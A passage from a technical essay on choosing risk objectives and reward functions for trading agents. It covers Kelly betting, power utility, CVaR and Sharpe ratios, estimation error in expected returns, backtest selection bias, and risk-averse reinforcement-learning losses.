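In Wei and Xu's model, the investor's best final wealth is constant in some market outcomes and a multiple or fraction of the Kelly bettor's in others, so he has to vary his exposure as if he were managing options. *Dynamic portfolio selection under range value-at-risk with logarithmic returns* (2026) extends their work to a measure that averages losses between two percentiles, excluding the most extreme ones. This makes the measure less sensitive to badly estimated extremes, but it gives an agent a reason to put its losses in the excluded part.

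A CVaR penalty can also be added to a utility function. *Data-Driven Dynamic Portfolio Selection with Vine Copula Simulation and Reinforcement Learning* (Gelissen and Yuan, 2026) trains an agent on power utility of final wealth, with a penalty at each step for the CVaR of the next period's losses. The penalty is proportional to the position, so it works like a fee on exposure, while the utility function keeps the position finite. With logarithmic utility and the example asset, a penalty of 1% of the monthly CVaR at 5% would lower the effective expected return from 6% to 4.6% a year and the exposure from 1.5 to 1.16. Over 22 months of trading shares and gold, an ensemble of Gelissen and Yuan's agents had a Sharpe ratio of 2.31 and beat six other methods. That record is too short to show much about the objective, and the other methods differed from the agents in more than the penalty.

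### The Sharpe ratio

The Sharpe ratio is the most common measure of risk-adjusted performance, but it doesn't change with exposure. The example asset has a ratio of 6/20 = 0.3 at an exposure of 1, and 12/40 = 0.3 at an exposure of 2. Staking 1% on the coin gives the same ratio per flip, 0.20, as staking 100%, which ruins the player at the first tail. An agent that maximises the Sharpe ratio has no reason to prefer any particular position size.

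The ratio is useful for choosing what to hold. The survey *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Financial Portfolios* (2019) writes Merton's formula as

L = S/(γσ),

where the Sharpe ratio measures the quality of the asset and γ sets the size. The volatility of the position is then S/γ. An owner who prefers to fix a volatility target of 10% has in effect chosen γ = 3 when the Sharpe ratio is 0.3. If the ratio rises to 0.6, the same target corresponds to γ = 6, whereas an owner whose γ stays at 3 would want the volatility to double.

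Computing the ratio from log-returns doesn't fix the problem. The average log-return divided by volatility is S − Lσ/2, which is 0.15 at full Kelly, 0.20 at an exposure of 1 and 0.29 at an exposure of 0.1. Because the ratio rises as exposure falls, an agent that maximises it shrinks its position towards zero.

The Sharpe ratio also has the same faults as the variance. The bet that usually gains 15% and occasionally loses 95% has a ratio of 0.40, almost twice the coin's. There is a 36% chance that 20 such bets pass without a loss, in which case the measured volatility is zero and the ratio is infinite. An agent trained on such a stretch of history would be rewarded for taking the bet.

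### Comparing the bets

The next table puts the objectives side by side for the coin and the example asset. The last three columns refer to the asset.

| Objective | Stake on the coin | Exposure to the asset | Growth above cash | Volatility | Chance of ever halving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-return (γ = 1) | 20% | 1.5 | 4.5% | 30% | 50% |
| Power utility, γ = 2 | 10.1% | 0.75 | 3.4% | 15% | 12.5% |
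| Half Kelly | 10% | 0.75 | 3.4% | 15% | 12.5% |
| CVaR of one period's log-return (one flip or one year), w = 0.1 | 9.1% | 0.56 | 2.7% | 11% | 5% |
| Variance of simple returns, λ = 3 | 6.9% | 0.5 | 2.5% | 10% | 3% |
| Power utility, γ = 3 | 6.7% | 0.5 | 2.5% | 10% | 3% |
| At most a 10% chance of losing 30% | 5.4% | 0.40 | 2.1% | 8% | 1.1% |
| Variance of log-returns, λ = 3 | 5.2% | 0.375 | 2.0% | 7.5% | 0.8% |
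| Power utility, γ = 5 | 4.1% | 0.3 | 1.6% | 6% | 0.2% |
| CVaR of simple returns | all or nothing | all or nothing | – | – | – |
| Sharpe ratio | any | any | – | – | – |

For most owners, power utility is the best starting point. The doubling question gives an estimate of γ, and the entropic form lets the designer write the objective in log-returns without changing the bets. Power utility handles crashes and long shots correctly if they appear in the agent's market model or training data. If they don't, no objective based on the agent's returns will make the agent avoid them.

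Fractional Kelly suits an agent that computes its bets from a formula and trades assets without large jumps. A variance penalty on log-returns also suits assets without large jumps, when the agent learns from rewards and trades often enough that each return is small. Neither is safe for an agent that can sell options or insurance, because both methods are inaccurate for the bets with the worst crashes.

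A drawdown limit is useful when a particular loss would have further consequences, for example if a lender would call in a loan or the owner knows he would lose his nerve. It works best alongside power utility, with the agent taking the smaller of the two bets. If the owner has γ = 2, allowing at most a 10% chance of losing 30% cuts his exposure from 0.75 to 0.40, but if he has γ = 5, the limit has no effect because his exposure is already below it.

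CVaR makes sense where a regulator or risk department already uses it to set limits. In that case, the designer should apply it to log-returns over a stated period or add it to a utility function. The Sharpe ratio is best kept for comparing strategies, with γ or a volatility target used to decide how much money to put into the chosen strategy.

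## Allowing for errors in the estimated edge

The last section assumed that the agent knows the coin's 60% or the asset's 6%. A real agent has to estimate these numbers, usually from past prices, and if it maximizes log return it sizes the bet as if the estimate were exact. That bet is too large even for an investor who cares only about growth. An owner may therefore want less than the estimated Kelly bet because he dislikes risk or, separately, because the agent is unsure of its edge.

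### Overestimates and underestimates

If the example asset really returns 6% a year above cash but the agent estimates 12%, the agent bets twice Kelly and gets no growth above cash. If it estimates 3%, it bets half Kelly and gives up only a quarter of the maximum growth.

Overestimates and underestimates look more equally harmful when they are off by the same number of percentage points, because the growth curve is symmetrical about its peak. An estimate six points too low leads to zero exposure, and one six points too high leads to twice Kelly, and both give zero growth. But an agent in cash can't lose anything, while an agent that stays at twice Kelly will sooner or later lose 90% of its money. The harm from underestimating is also limited, since an agent that can't sell short does no worse than cash, but the harm from overestimating has no limit. An estimate nine points too high leads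 to an exposure of 3.75, at which wealth shrinks by 5.6% a year.

Underestimating volatility has the same effect. If volatility turns out to be 28% instead of 20%, the Kelly exposure is half what the agent thought, so the agent is again betting about twice Kelly.

### The cost of treating an estimate as the truth

Suppose the agent knows the asset's volatility σ and estimates its expected return above cash, m, from T years of data. The average return above cash over those years, m̂, equals m on average and has a standard error of σ/√T. After ten years the standard error is 6.3 percentage points, which is larger than the 6% edge.

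The agent holds the exposure m̂/σ², so its growth rate is

m̂m/σ² − m̂²/(2σ²).

Now average over all the histories the agent might have seen. The average of m̂ is m, and the average of m̂² is m² + σ²/T. With S = m/σ, this gives

expected growth = S²/2 − 1/(2T).

The first term is the growth of an agent that knows its edge, and the second is the growth lost to errors in estimating it. For the example asset with ten years of data, expected growth is 4.5% − 5% = −0.5% a year, so the agent would do better in cash even though the asset is good and the estimate is unbiased. About one time in six, the estimated edge is more than twice the true edge. About as often, the asset looks worse than cash and the agent sells it short. Forbidding short sales raises expected growth only to 0.8%.

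Sampling prices more often improves the agent's estimate of volatility but not of the edge, because the log-returns within a year add up to the same total however finely the agent divides the year.

An agent that holds a share c of the estimated Kelly exposure has expected growth of cS² − c²(S² + 1/T)/2, which is highest at

c = S²/(S² + 1/T).

The best growth is then c times S²/2. With ten years of data, c is 0.47 and growth is 2.1%, so about half Kelly is right here even for an investor with log utility. The table shows the results for other lengths of history, using the example asset's true Sharpe ratio of 0.3.

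| Years of data | Growth at full estimated Kelly | Best share c | Growth at the best share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −5.5% | 0.31 | 1.4% |
| 10 | −0.5% | 0.47 | 2.1% |
| 25 | 2.5% | 0.69 | 3.1% |
| 50 | 3.5% | 0.82 | 3.7% |
| 100 | 4.0% | 0.90 | 4.1% |

The formula for c contains the true Sharpe ratio, which the agent doesn't know, but a believable upper limit on the ratio also puts an upper limit on c. If the designer is sure that the ratio is below 0.5, ten years of data justify at most 0.25/(0.25 + 0.1), or 71%, of the estimated Kelly bet.

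The coin works in much the same way. A player who sees 24 flips of the 60% coin and stakes the edge he observes should cut that stake by about half. If he doesn't cut it at all, his expected log-return is minus infinity, because there is about one chance in 200,000 that he sees 24 heads, concludes that the coin always lands heads and stakes everything.

Baker and McHale (2013), in *Optimal betting under parameter uncertainty*, show that a bettor who has only an estimate of the chance of winning gets better results on new bets by shrinking the stake. Their shrunken stakes beat the raw Kelly bet both in a simulation and on tennis betting data, and one of their estimates of the right reduction can be worked out roughly by hand. *Modified Kelly Criteria*, a paper on sports betting, also arrives at smaller stakes, but finds that their size can vary markedly with the measure of error the bettor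 minimises.

### When an estimate needs no reduction

An uncertain probability isn't always a reason to bet less. Moffitt (2017), in *Why Markets Are Inefficient*, states that if the chance of winning varies at random, a growth-maximising bettor should use its average. For example, if a coin is equally likely to have a 50% or a 70% chance of heads, the chance of heads on the next flip is 60%, and the Kelly stake at even odds is 20% of the bankroll.

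The post *Never Go Full Kelly* argues instead that betting too much and betting too little don't reduce growth equally, so full Kelly is wrong even if the uncertainty about the probability is symmetrical. This is true if the stake varies randomly around the right one. On the 60% coin, staking 10 points too much loses slightly more growth than staking 10 points too little, so a bettor whose stake varies this way should aim slightly low. But the argument fails if the bettor's 60% is already the average of all the probabilities he considers possible, because growth at any given stake is linear in the probability.

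The two positions are compatible because a sample average, unlike the agent's belief, leaves out what the agent knew before it saw the data. Suppose the Sharpe ratios of assets like this one are scattered around zero with a standard deviation of 0.3. After ten years with an average return of 6%, Bayes' rule gives an expected return of 6% × 0.09/(0.09 + 0.1), or 2.8%. The multiplier is 0.47, as before. Full Kelly for an expected return of 2.8% is an exposure of 0.71, and a growth investor has no reason to reduce it further.

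*Optimal Betting* (2025) reports that Rising and Wyner found the same equivalence by shrinking the estimated market return towards the lower risk-free rate. Full Kelly on the reduced estimate matches fractional Kelly with full information, so the designer can shrink either the forecast or the position.

Methods that don't rely on such prior beliefs are less settled. *Tackling estimation risk in Kelly investing using options* (2025) calls the loss from estimation error an open issue. The paper adds an option to the available assets in a simplified market, where the price can only move up or down by set amounts each period. It proves that a suitable mixture of two Kelly portfolios is then robust to estimation error in the long term, though the proof may not carry over unchanged to real prices.

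### Many assets

With N assets to estimate, the cost grows to N/(2T). Kan and Zhou (2005), in *Optimal Portfolio Choice with Parameter Uncertainty*, derive this result for an investor with any relative risk aversion γ. If the investor knows the volatilities and correlations, the expected value of a portfolio built from estimated returns is

S²/(2γ) − N/(2γT),

where S is the Sharpe ratio of the best possible portfolio. When S² is below N/T, the investor is better off in cash. The best share of the estimated portfolio becomes S²/(S² + N/T).

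An uncorrelated asset raises S² by the square of its own Sharpe ratio, but if the agent trusts its estimates, estimation error subtracts 1/T from that gain. With ten years of data, the asset needs a Sharpe ratio above 0.32 to be worth adding. The example asset's Sharpe ratio is only 0.3, so holding ten uncorrelated assets like it instead of one lowers expected growth from −0.5% to −5%.

Kan and Zhou apply their formulas to ten portfolios of New York shares sorted by company size. At γ = 3, an investor who knew the true averages, volatilities and correlations would value the best mix at 0.42% a month above cash. With thirty years of monthly data, every standard way of plugging in the estimates has a negative expected value. The best annual Sharpe ratio is 0.55, so a Kelly investor who knew the best mix could expect growth of 15% a year. Having to estimate the ten averages from thirty years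 of data lowers that expected growth by 17 percentage points. The share c is 0.48, so even thirty years of data justify only about half Kelly.

Errors in volatilities and correlations add to the loss. In 1993 Vijay Chopra and William Ziemba found in simulations that errors in average returns do far more damage than errors in the other inputs, and many later researchers ignored those other errors. Kan and Zhou also find that errors in the averages often cause more than ten times as much loss when there are few assets and a long history. With ten assets and five years of monthly data, the two kinds of error compound each other, and the extra loss is almost as large as the loss from the averages alone. The agent also takes positions that are 25% too large on average, because small samples make some combinations of assets look safer than they are.

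With many assets, there is therefore a better response than scaling everything down. Kan and Zhou add a third holding, the mix of risky assets with the lowest estimated volatility, whose weights don't depend on the estimated returns. This amounts to pulling each asset's estimated return towards a common average. In their simulations, with forty years of data, this rule was worth 0.21% a month, half what perfect knowledge would give. Their theory assumes normally distributed returns. *Optimal Portfolio Choice* (2024) extends it to returns with more extreme values and argues that ignoring them misstates the loss from estimation error.

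### Picking the best of many backtests

A designer usually tests many strategies on past data, a procedure called backtesting, and invests in the one with the highest measured return. On average, that measurement overstates the strategy's true return, even if each estimate is unbiased, because picking the highest result favors strategies that were lucky in the test.

Suppose that none of the strategies has any edge. Each Sharpe ratio measured over ten years then has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.32, but the highest is well above zero. The table shows the result of betting full Kelly on the strategy with the highest measured ratio, when the strategies are independent and each has a volatility of 20%.

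| Strategies tested | Average Sharpe ratio of the best | Kelly exposure it suggests | True growth at that exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.49 | 2.4 | −12% |
| 100 | 0.79 | 4.0 | −31% |
| 1,000 | 1.03 | 5.1 | −53% |

The best of N strategies with no edge has a Sharpe ratio of roughly √(2 ln N / T) over T years of data. This matches a true Sharpe ratio of S once N reaches about e^(S²T/2). With ten years of data, that is about 150 strategies for a true ratio of 1 and fewer than two for a true ratio of 0.3. Li (2026), in *The Axiomatic Trader*, derives a limit of this form from assumptions about how far markets repeat themselves, and uses a smaller T when trades overlap or market conditions persist for long periods.

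Li treats the limit as a budget that model complexity and searching both use up. The largest safe bet is 1/(1 + u) of the Kelly bet, where u is the share of the budget used, so a researcher who has used it all should bet no more than half Kelly. Li also recommends using the average of several models, each trained on slightly altered data, instead of the single best fit.

The Bayesian correction can also handle selection if it accounts for every strategy tested. Suppose the true Sharpe ratios of 100 strategies have a standard deviation of 0.3. Adding noise of 0.32 raises the standard deviation of the measured ratios to 0.44, and the best measured ratio is about 1.09. The correction multiplies this by 0.47, giving an expected true ratio of 0.52. Full Kelly on the measured ratio bets a little over twice the right amount and loses about 3% a year, while Kelly on the reduced ratio grows at 13%.

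The multiplier depends on how much the true ratios vary, and a designer can estimate that only by keeping the results of strategies that failed. If the measured ratios of all 100 strategies have a standard deviation of 0.32, noise accounts for all of the variation, so the multiplier is zero and even the best strategy gets no money.

These corrections don't fix a backtest that is biased towards profit. Xia and colleagues examined 80 studies of language-model traders, of which 50 reported splitting their data in time order and 47 reported explicit trading costs. Without a split in time order, a system may have learned from events that came after the trades it is tested on. Adding more years of such data makes the biased estimate look more certain.

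### Beliefs closer to the truth than the market's

In a betting market, the size of the edge depends on how wrong the odds are. Let p* be the true probabilities of the outcomes, p the agent's estimates and q the probabilities implied by the odds. A dollar bet on outcome x pays 1/q(x) dollars if x happens. A Kelly bettor divides all its wealth among the outcomes in proportion to p, so its wealth is multiplied by p(x)/q(x) if x happens. For example, if it thinks an even-money coin lands heads 60% of the time, it puts 60 cents of each dollar on heads and 40 on tails, which is the same as betting 20 cents on heads and keeping the rest.

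The average log-return is therefore the sum over outcomes of p* ln(p/q), and Grady, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *KellyBench*, a test of language models as football bettors, write it as

growth = D(p*‖q) − D(p*‖p).

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(a‖b), is the average of ln(a/b) when outcomes follow a. It is zero when a and b are the same and positive otherwise. Growth is positive only if the agent's probabilities are closer to the true ones, by this measure, than the market's are.

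A bettor's growth rate is the market's distance from the true probability minus his own, measured by relative entropy. For the 60% coin at even money, the market's distance is 2.0%, which is the Kelly growth rate per flip. A bettor who believes in 70% is 2.3% from the truth, so he loses about 0.2% a flip although he is right that heads is the better bet. *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions* (2023) models a bettor who acts on a perceived probability close to one half. If his true edge is e and he perceives e′, his growth rate is about e′(2e − e′)/2, which is positive only while the perceived edge is less than twice the true one. Trading costs and bookmakers' margins make this condition stricter.

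Fractional Kelly lets an agent profit from beliefs that are worse than the market's. Morse shows that staking a share k of the Kelly bet is the same as staking full Kelly on a weighted average of the bettor's and the market's probabilities, with weight k on the bettor's. Suppose the market's probabilities are off by 5 percentage points and the agent's by 6, with independent errors, on bets near even odds. At full Kelly, the agent loses about 0.22% a bet. If it stakes 41% of the Kelly bet, it gains about 0.21% a bet, because the errors partly cancel and the weighted average is off by only 3.8 points.

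The gain vanishes if the agent's errors match the market's. *Beating the market with a bad predictive model* (2020) finds that, other things equal, lower correlation between the trader's estimates and the market's consistently raises the profits of fractional Kelly but does not affect those of full Kelly. Training a model to imitate market prices therefore makes it more accurate but reduces its edge.

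The case for smaller stakes also applies to bets with many possible outcomes. *Kelly betting on horse races with uncertainty in probability estimates* (Metel, 2017) compared ways of betting on races using probabilities from a statistical model. Robust optimisation, which chooses bets that hold up when the probabilities are somewhat wrong, earned the most and staked much less than standard Kelly.

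### What a higher γ can't fix

Raising γ reduces the loss from a false edge but does not eliminate it, because the position stays above zero as long as the estimated edge does. If the true edge is zero but the estimate is 6%, a log-return agent holds an exposure of 1.5 and loses 4.5% a year to volatility drag. An agent with γ = 3 holds 0.5 and loses 0.5%, and at γ = 5 the loss is 0.2%. If trading costs make the true return −2%, the γ = 3 agent loses 1.5% a year.

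A higher γ also doesn't make errors in the agent's estimates less harmful relative to the gain from investing, by its owner's own standards, because Kan and Zhou's formula divides both the gain and the loss by γ. With ten years of data on the example asset, an owner with γ = 3 who trusts the estimate gets a result worth slightly less to him than cash, just as a log investor does. His usual bet is a third of the estimated Kelly bet, and he should hold 0.47 of that, or 16% of the estimated Kelly bet.

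Some researchers raise γ to allow for estimation error. *An Empirical Assessment of Characteristics and Optimal Portfolios* (2021) builds share portfolios from companies' characteristics and finds that they perform poorly on new data if the fitting procedure uses the investor's own γ, and better if it uses a higher one. This is workable when the estimates are all about equally uncertain, but it shrinks a bet based on fifty years of data as much as one based on two years.

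A rule that can decline to bet deals with false edges more directly. Kan and Zhou describe one by Garlappi, Uppal and Wang, which holds only cash until the measured Sharpe ratio is too high to plausibly be luck. At the strict setting Kan and Zhou tested, the rule would bet on a single asset only if ten years of monthly data gave a yearly ratio above 0.83. Of the rules they could implement with five years of data on ten assets, it did least badly, though its expected value was still negative. With longer histories it kept too much in cash, and shrinking the estimated portfolio did better.

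### Keeping the two reductions apart

A designer can separate the two reasons for betting less than Kelly by asking what the agent should do if it knew the true edge. An owner with γ = 3 would still want a third of the Kelly bet, but the reduction for estimation error would disappear. That reduction also shrinks as evidence accumulates: in the first table, c rises from 0.31 after five years to 0.90 after a hundred, while 1/γ stays the same. Moffitt notes that a bettor who keeps re-estimating an unknown win probability, and stakes accordingly, ends up with the same long-run growth rate as one who knew it from the start. The loss along the way can still be large. On the asset, an agent that stakes full Kelly on its updated estimate gives up 1/(2T) of growth a year. Between the tenth and fiftieth years this adds up to 0.8 in log wealth, which leaves the agent with less than half the money it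 would have had if it had known the edge.

This assumes that old data describe the same edge. *Computing efficient frontiers* notes that a longer history reduces estimation error but is more likely to include years when the market was different. If only the last ten years are relevant, c for the example asset stays at 0.47 permanently.

It is safest to correct the forecast before applying the owner's γ. For the asset with ten years of data, the forecast falls from 6% to 2.8%, and dividing by γσ² with γ = 3 gives an exposure of 0.24. Designers often correct twice by shrinking the forecast and then using half Kelly "because the estimates are uncertain". For a growth investor, the second correction needlessly cuts expected growth from 2.1% to 1.6% a year. Bill Benter, who bet on Hong Kong horse races with a computer model, blended its probabilities with the public's and also staked a fraction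 of Kelly. Grady and colleagues describe the fractional stake as a guard against estimation error. Using both methods is consistent if the fraction covers only the error left in the blended probabilities.

A long horizon justifies one more reduction in exposure for an owner with γ above 1. If the edge is lower than he thinks, it is lower every year, so the errors accumulate instead of averaging out. Barberis finds in *Investing for the Long Run when Returns Are Predictable* that long-horizon investors who ignore this uncertainty may hold far too much in shares. In the example, the corrected forecast of 2.8% still has a standard error of 4.4 points. Over ten years at a fixed exposure, this uncertainty raises the variance of the asset's total return by almost half, and the best exposure for γ = 3 falls from 0.24 to 0.18. An agent with a log-return objective makes no such adjustment, because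 it is indifferent to the spread of its total log-return, including the spread caused by uncertainty about the edge.

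## Writing the objective as a reward for a learning agent

The bets in the last few sections came from formulas, but a learning agent learns only from its rewards. The designer therefore needs a reward whose total ranks bets as the owner would. Most designers start from the log-return. Filos argues that maximising cumulative log-returns accounts for profit but not risk, so agents trained this way should turn out highly volatile.

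Whether this is true depends on which of two rewards, both called log-return, the agent receives. They are easy to mix up in code.

### Wealth log-returns and position-weighted log-returns

In an early chapter, Filos correctly defines a portfolio's log-return as the logarithm of one plus the weighted sum of simple returns. The reward formula with trading costs also correctly puts the costs inside the logarithm, since they are paid out of wealth. But the section on "log rewards" only lists a log-return for each asset and gives no rule for combining them with the portfolio's weights into a single number.

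A programmer working from that section could use either of two rewards. For an exposure L to one asset with simple return r, the wealth log-return is ln(1 + Lr), the change in the log of the agent's wealth. The position-weighted log-return is L × ln(1 + r), the position multiplied by the asset's own log-return. The table shows the yearly average of each for the example asset.

| Exposure | Wealth log-return | Position-weighted log-return |
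|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5% | 2% |
| 1 | 4% | 4% |
| 1.5 | 4.5% | 6% |
| 2 | 4% | 8% |
| 3 | 0% | 12% |
| 5 | −20% | 20% |

The wealth log-return peaks at the Kelly exposure of 1.5. The position-weighted log-return rises in a straight line with exposure, so the agent takes the largest exposure the designer allows. Trading more often doesn't close the gap between the two, which stays at about L(L − 1)σ²/2 a year at exposure L.

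The two formulas give exactly the same reward at exposures of 0 and 1, so testing the code on an agent that is always either fully in cash or fully invested in one asset won't reveal the mistake.

The position-weighted reward also gives the agent no reason to diversify. Suppose it can split its money between two uncorrelated assets like the one in the example. Its reward averages 4% a year whether it holds one asset or half of each, but its true growth rises from 4% to 5% with the mix, which has half the variance. With ten such assets in equal parts, growth would be 5.8% and the average reward would still be 4%. The agents in the thesis hold positive weights that add up to one, so they can't borrow. With position-weighted rewards, such an agent would put everything into the asset with the highest expected log-return.

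The same formula causes two more errors. An asset with an expected return of 1.5% above cash and a volatility of 20% has an average log-return of −0.5%. A position-weighted agent that can sell short will therefore short it up to the cap, although the Kelly bet is to hold 37.5% of wealth in it. The reward also stays finite when the agent loses all its wealth. If the asset falls by half in one step, an agent with an exposure of 2 has nothing left, but its position-weighted reward is −139%.

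The complaint that log-return rewards penalize risk too little is right about position-weighted log-returns, which don't penalize it at all. Wealth log-returns do penalize risk, through volatility drag, by the right amount for an owner with risk aversion γ = 1. That penalty is too small for an owner with γ = 3, and the rest of this section covers rewards for that owner.

### Why other attitudes to risk are harder

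The reward for logarithmic utility is the change in ln W, which equals ln K, where W is the agent's wealth and K is the step's growth factor. A 5% gain earns the same reward whether the agent has a thousand dollars or a million, so the agent can learn to bet well without tracking its wealth. For every other utility in the power family, the reward depends on wealth.

A reward is Markovian if it depends only on the current state, meaning the information the agent sees, and on the action the agent takes. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that, when the discount factor δ is at least 0.5, two Markovian rewards can rank every possible sequence of states and actions the same way by their totals only if one total equals the other multiplied by a positive constant, plus a constant.

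Applying a risk-averse utility function to the total of some reward doesn't change how sequences are ranked, because utility rises with the total. But the function is curved, so it isn't a multiple of the total plus a constant, and by the theorem no Markovian reward adds up to it. Skalse and Abate list exponential, power, logarithmic and quadratic utility of a total as standard cases that can't be written this way.

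The logarithm is on that list, but the log-return still works as a reward because the agent adds up a different quantity. If the total is dollar profits, no reward on the same states adds up to the logarithm of that total. When the agent instead chooses a fraction of wealth and the total is log-returns, logarithmic utility needs no further transformation. Power utility with γ = 3 still does, because it equals −e^(−2x) up to a constant factor, where x is the total log-return, and this is one of the exponential cases the theorem excludes.

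For example, with one flip of the 60% coin left, the player who wants $100 and has no use for more should stake all his money if he has $40 but only $10 if he has $90. For any Markovian reward, some best policy acts the same way whenever the state is the same. If the state describes the coin but not the money, no such policy can stake different amounts in the two cases.

Skalse and Abate require a reward to rank every policy correctly, including the bad ones. If the reward only had to make one chosen policy come out best, a suitable reward would exist for any fixed rule that maps states to actions. They justify the stricter standard by pointing out that training seldom finds the best policy in a complex problem, so the reward has to guide the agent correctly among imperfect ones. Trading agents also seldom find the best policy, so the same reasoning applies to them.

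### Utility increments with wealth in the state

The remedy is to tell the agent how much money it has. With wealth W in the state, the designer can pay it the change in utility at each step,

reward = U(WK) − U(W).

If each step's reward is the change in the utility of the agent's wealth, the rewards add up to the utility of final wealth minus the utility of starting wealth. This is true for any utility function because the intermediate utilities cancel, as intermediate wealth does in a sum of log-returns. Gelissen and Yuan define their rewards this way. Their agent's state contains the market history, its wealth as a multiple of the starting sum, and its current holdings.

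The theorem still applies to the enlarged state if every conceivable sequence counts, including those in which wealth jumps from $1 to $50 without a profit. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that a curved utility can be possible when only some sequences can occur. They consider relying on this a poor solution, because the designer would need detailed knowledge of the environment and the reward might fail in a different one. That objection is weak in trading, where the designer only needs to know that new wealth equals old wealth times the growth factor, a bookkeeping rule that holds in every market.

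For power utility the increment is

W^(1−γ) × (K^(1−γ) − 1)/(1 − γ).

At γ = 3 the factor in front is 1/W². An agent that starts with a wealth of 1 and gains 10% receives a reward of 0.087. If it then loses 10%, the reward is −0.097, whereas the same percentage loss from its starting wealth would have given −0.117. The two rewards sum to −0.010, which is U(0.99) − U(1).

That factor can make training difficult. For an agent with γ = 5, a given percentage gain gives sixteen times the initial reward after wealth has halved, and one ten-thousandth of it after wealth has grown tenfold, so the agent learns almost nothing from the later part of a successful run. Short training runs that all begin at a wealth of 1 limit how far the factor moves from 1.

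Another option is to drop the factor and give the agent a reward of (K^(1−γ) − 1)/(1 − γ) at every step. The bets are still right if returns are independent from one step to the next and trading is free, since an investor with power utility bets the same fraction at any wealth and over any horizon. They are wrong when today's returns help predict later ones, because the agent leaves out the hedge that Lleo and Runggaldier describe.

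Gelissen and Yuan subtract a CVaR charge from the reward in each period, and they note that the sum of these charges isn't the CVaR of the final loss. Because they measure losses per unit of current wealth, the charge also lacks the factor W^(1−γ) that scales the utility increments. For an agent with γ = 3, doubling wealth cuts the utility increments to a quarter but leaves the charge unchanged. With a charge of 1% of the monthly CVaR at 5% on the example asset, and each period judged by itself, the best exposure is 0.39 at starting wealth, 0.04 after wealth has doubled, and 0.47 after it has halved. Multiplying the charge by W^(1−γ) as well keeps the best exposure the same as wealth changes. The problem doesn't arise with logarithmic utility, where the factor is always 1.

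### The exponential Bellman equation

A designer can instead keep the log-return as the reward and change how the agent learns from it. Many learning agents estimate the value of each state, V(s), which is the total reward they expect from there on. They use the Bellman equation,

V(s) = E[x + V(s′)],

where x is the next reward and s′ the next state. The value of a state is the average of the next reward plus the value of wherever the agent ends up.

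The entropic criterion from the section on risk penalties, which is power utility of final wealth in log-return form, has an equation of the same shape. With θ = γ − 1,

V(s) = −(1/θ) ln E[e^(−θ(x + V(s′)))].

V(s) is now the certainty equivalent of all future returns, expressed as a log-return, and it doesn't depend on wealth. On the 60% coin at γ = 3, each flip is worth a guaranteed log-return of 0.68%, so a state with ten flips left is worth 6.8% at any level of wealth.

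The logarithm outside the average is a problem in training because learning agents usually estimate an average from one sampled step at a time. If the designer puts a single sample y = x + V(s′) into the formula, the logarithm undoes the exponential and gives back y, so the agent learns the plain average and bets as if γ were 1.

One solution is to train the agent to reduce the squared difference between e^(−θV(s)) and e^(−θy), because the average of e^(−θy) is the right target. *Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning with Itakura-Saito Loss* (Udovichenko, Croissant and colleagues, 2025) shows why this is unstable. For small errors, the squared difference is proportional to the ordinary squared error multiplied by e^(−2θV(s)). The weight therefore depends on the level of the value, which should be irrelevant. It is close to zero when the value is high and very large when the value is very negative.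 An agent with γ = 5 that trades a strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 2 for two and a half years has a value of about 1 at the start and 0 at the end. An error at the start gets about one three-thousandth of the weight of the same error at the end.

They recommend a loss function based on the Itakura–Saito distance, a measure from audio processing that compares two positive numbers by their ratio. They credit its first use for this purpose to the work of Murray and colleagues on hedging. Write d = V(s) − y for the amount by which the estimate exceeds the sampled outcome. The loss is

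(e^(θd) − θd − 1)/θ²,

and each sample changes the estimate by

−η(e^(θd) − 1)/θ,

where η is the learning rate. The estimate settles where the upward and downward changes balance, which is where the average of e^(θ(V(s) − y)) is 1. Solving for V(s) gives the exponential Bellman equation exactly. Only the error d enters, so the level of the value no longer matters. At γ = 3, an outcome 20 points worse than the estimate lowers it 1.5 times as much as an outcome 20 points better raises it.

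In one test, Udovichenko and colleagues trained agents with a high risk coefficient to hedge an option, running each loss five times. All five runs with the squared difference of exponentials failed, while the Itakura–Saito runs converged. Runs with a third loss, from an earlier paper, also converged, but that loss gives the right values only when outcomes are normally distributed. Agents trained with it learned the wrong values in a test with a quadratic final payoff. This would matter for an agent that can sell options.

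The part of the agent that chooses bets has to change too. If it still used the plain average while the value estimates accounted for risk, the two parts would have different attitudes to risk. In their portfolio and hedging tests, the part that chooses bets learns to minimise the average of e^(−θ(x + V(s′) − V(s))), which gives disappointing outcomes more weight than pleasant surprises.

### A quadratic penalty at every step

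Ritter proposes a reward that works with ordinary learning methods and needs no wealth in the state. If Δw is the dollar profit over one step and μ̂ an estimate of its average, the reward is

Δw − (κ/2)(Δw − μ̂)².

The average reward is the mean profit minus κ/2 times the variance of the profit. Ritter shows that the total reward matches expected utility of final wealth under two assumptions. Returns must follow a distribution for which some mean–variance trade-off gives the same strategy as the investor's utility function. The normal distribution qualifies, and so do many with fatter tails, such as Student's t. Profits in different periods must also be independent, so that their variances add up to the variance of the total.

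The average profit μ̂ is hard to estimate because it depends on the strategy the agent is still learning. Ritter suggests setting it to zero at first. This overstates the variance by a fraction equal to the square of the per-step Sharpe ratio. For a strategy with a yearly Sharpe ratio of 2, the overstatement is 1.6% with daily steps and 33% with monthly steps, so setting μ̂ to zero is safe only for an agent that trades often or has a modest Sharpe ratio.

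Since profits are in dollars, γ is κ times wealth. The κ of 0.0001 in Ritter's example is a γ of 3 for an account of $30,000 and a γ of 100 for an account of a million. For an account that reinvests, the designer can use the portfolio's simple return r_p in place of the dollar profit:

r_p − (γ/2)r_p².

At γ = 1 this reward is the first two terms of the series for ln(1 + r_p), so other values of γ extend the log-return to other attitudes to risk. On the example asset its yearly average is Merton's objective, Lm − γL²σ²/2. The reward works badly for large moves. At γ = 3 it starts to fall once a gain passes 33%, and the penalty for a total loss is only 2.5, the same as for a gain of 167%.

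The assumption of independent profits fails when the agent is unsure of its edge, because an error in its estimate carries over from one period to the next. A penalty at each step accounts only for that step's variance, so an agent trained this way would not learn to reduce its exposure from 0.24 to 0.18 for a ten-year horizon, as described in the last section. An agent trained on utility increments can learn this reduction if the simulator draws a new edge for each training run and keeps it fixed until the run ends.

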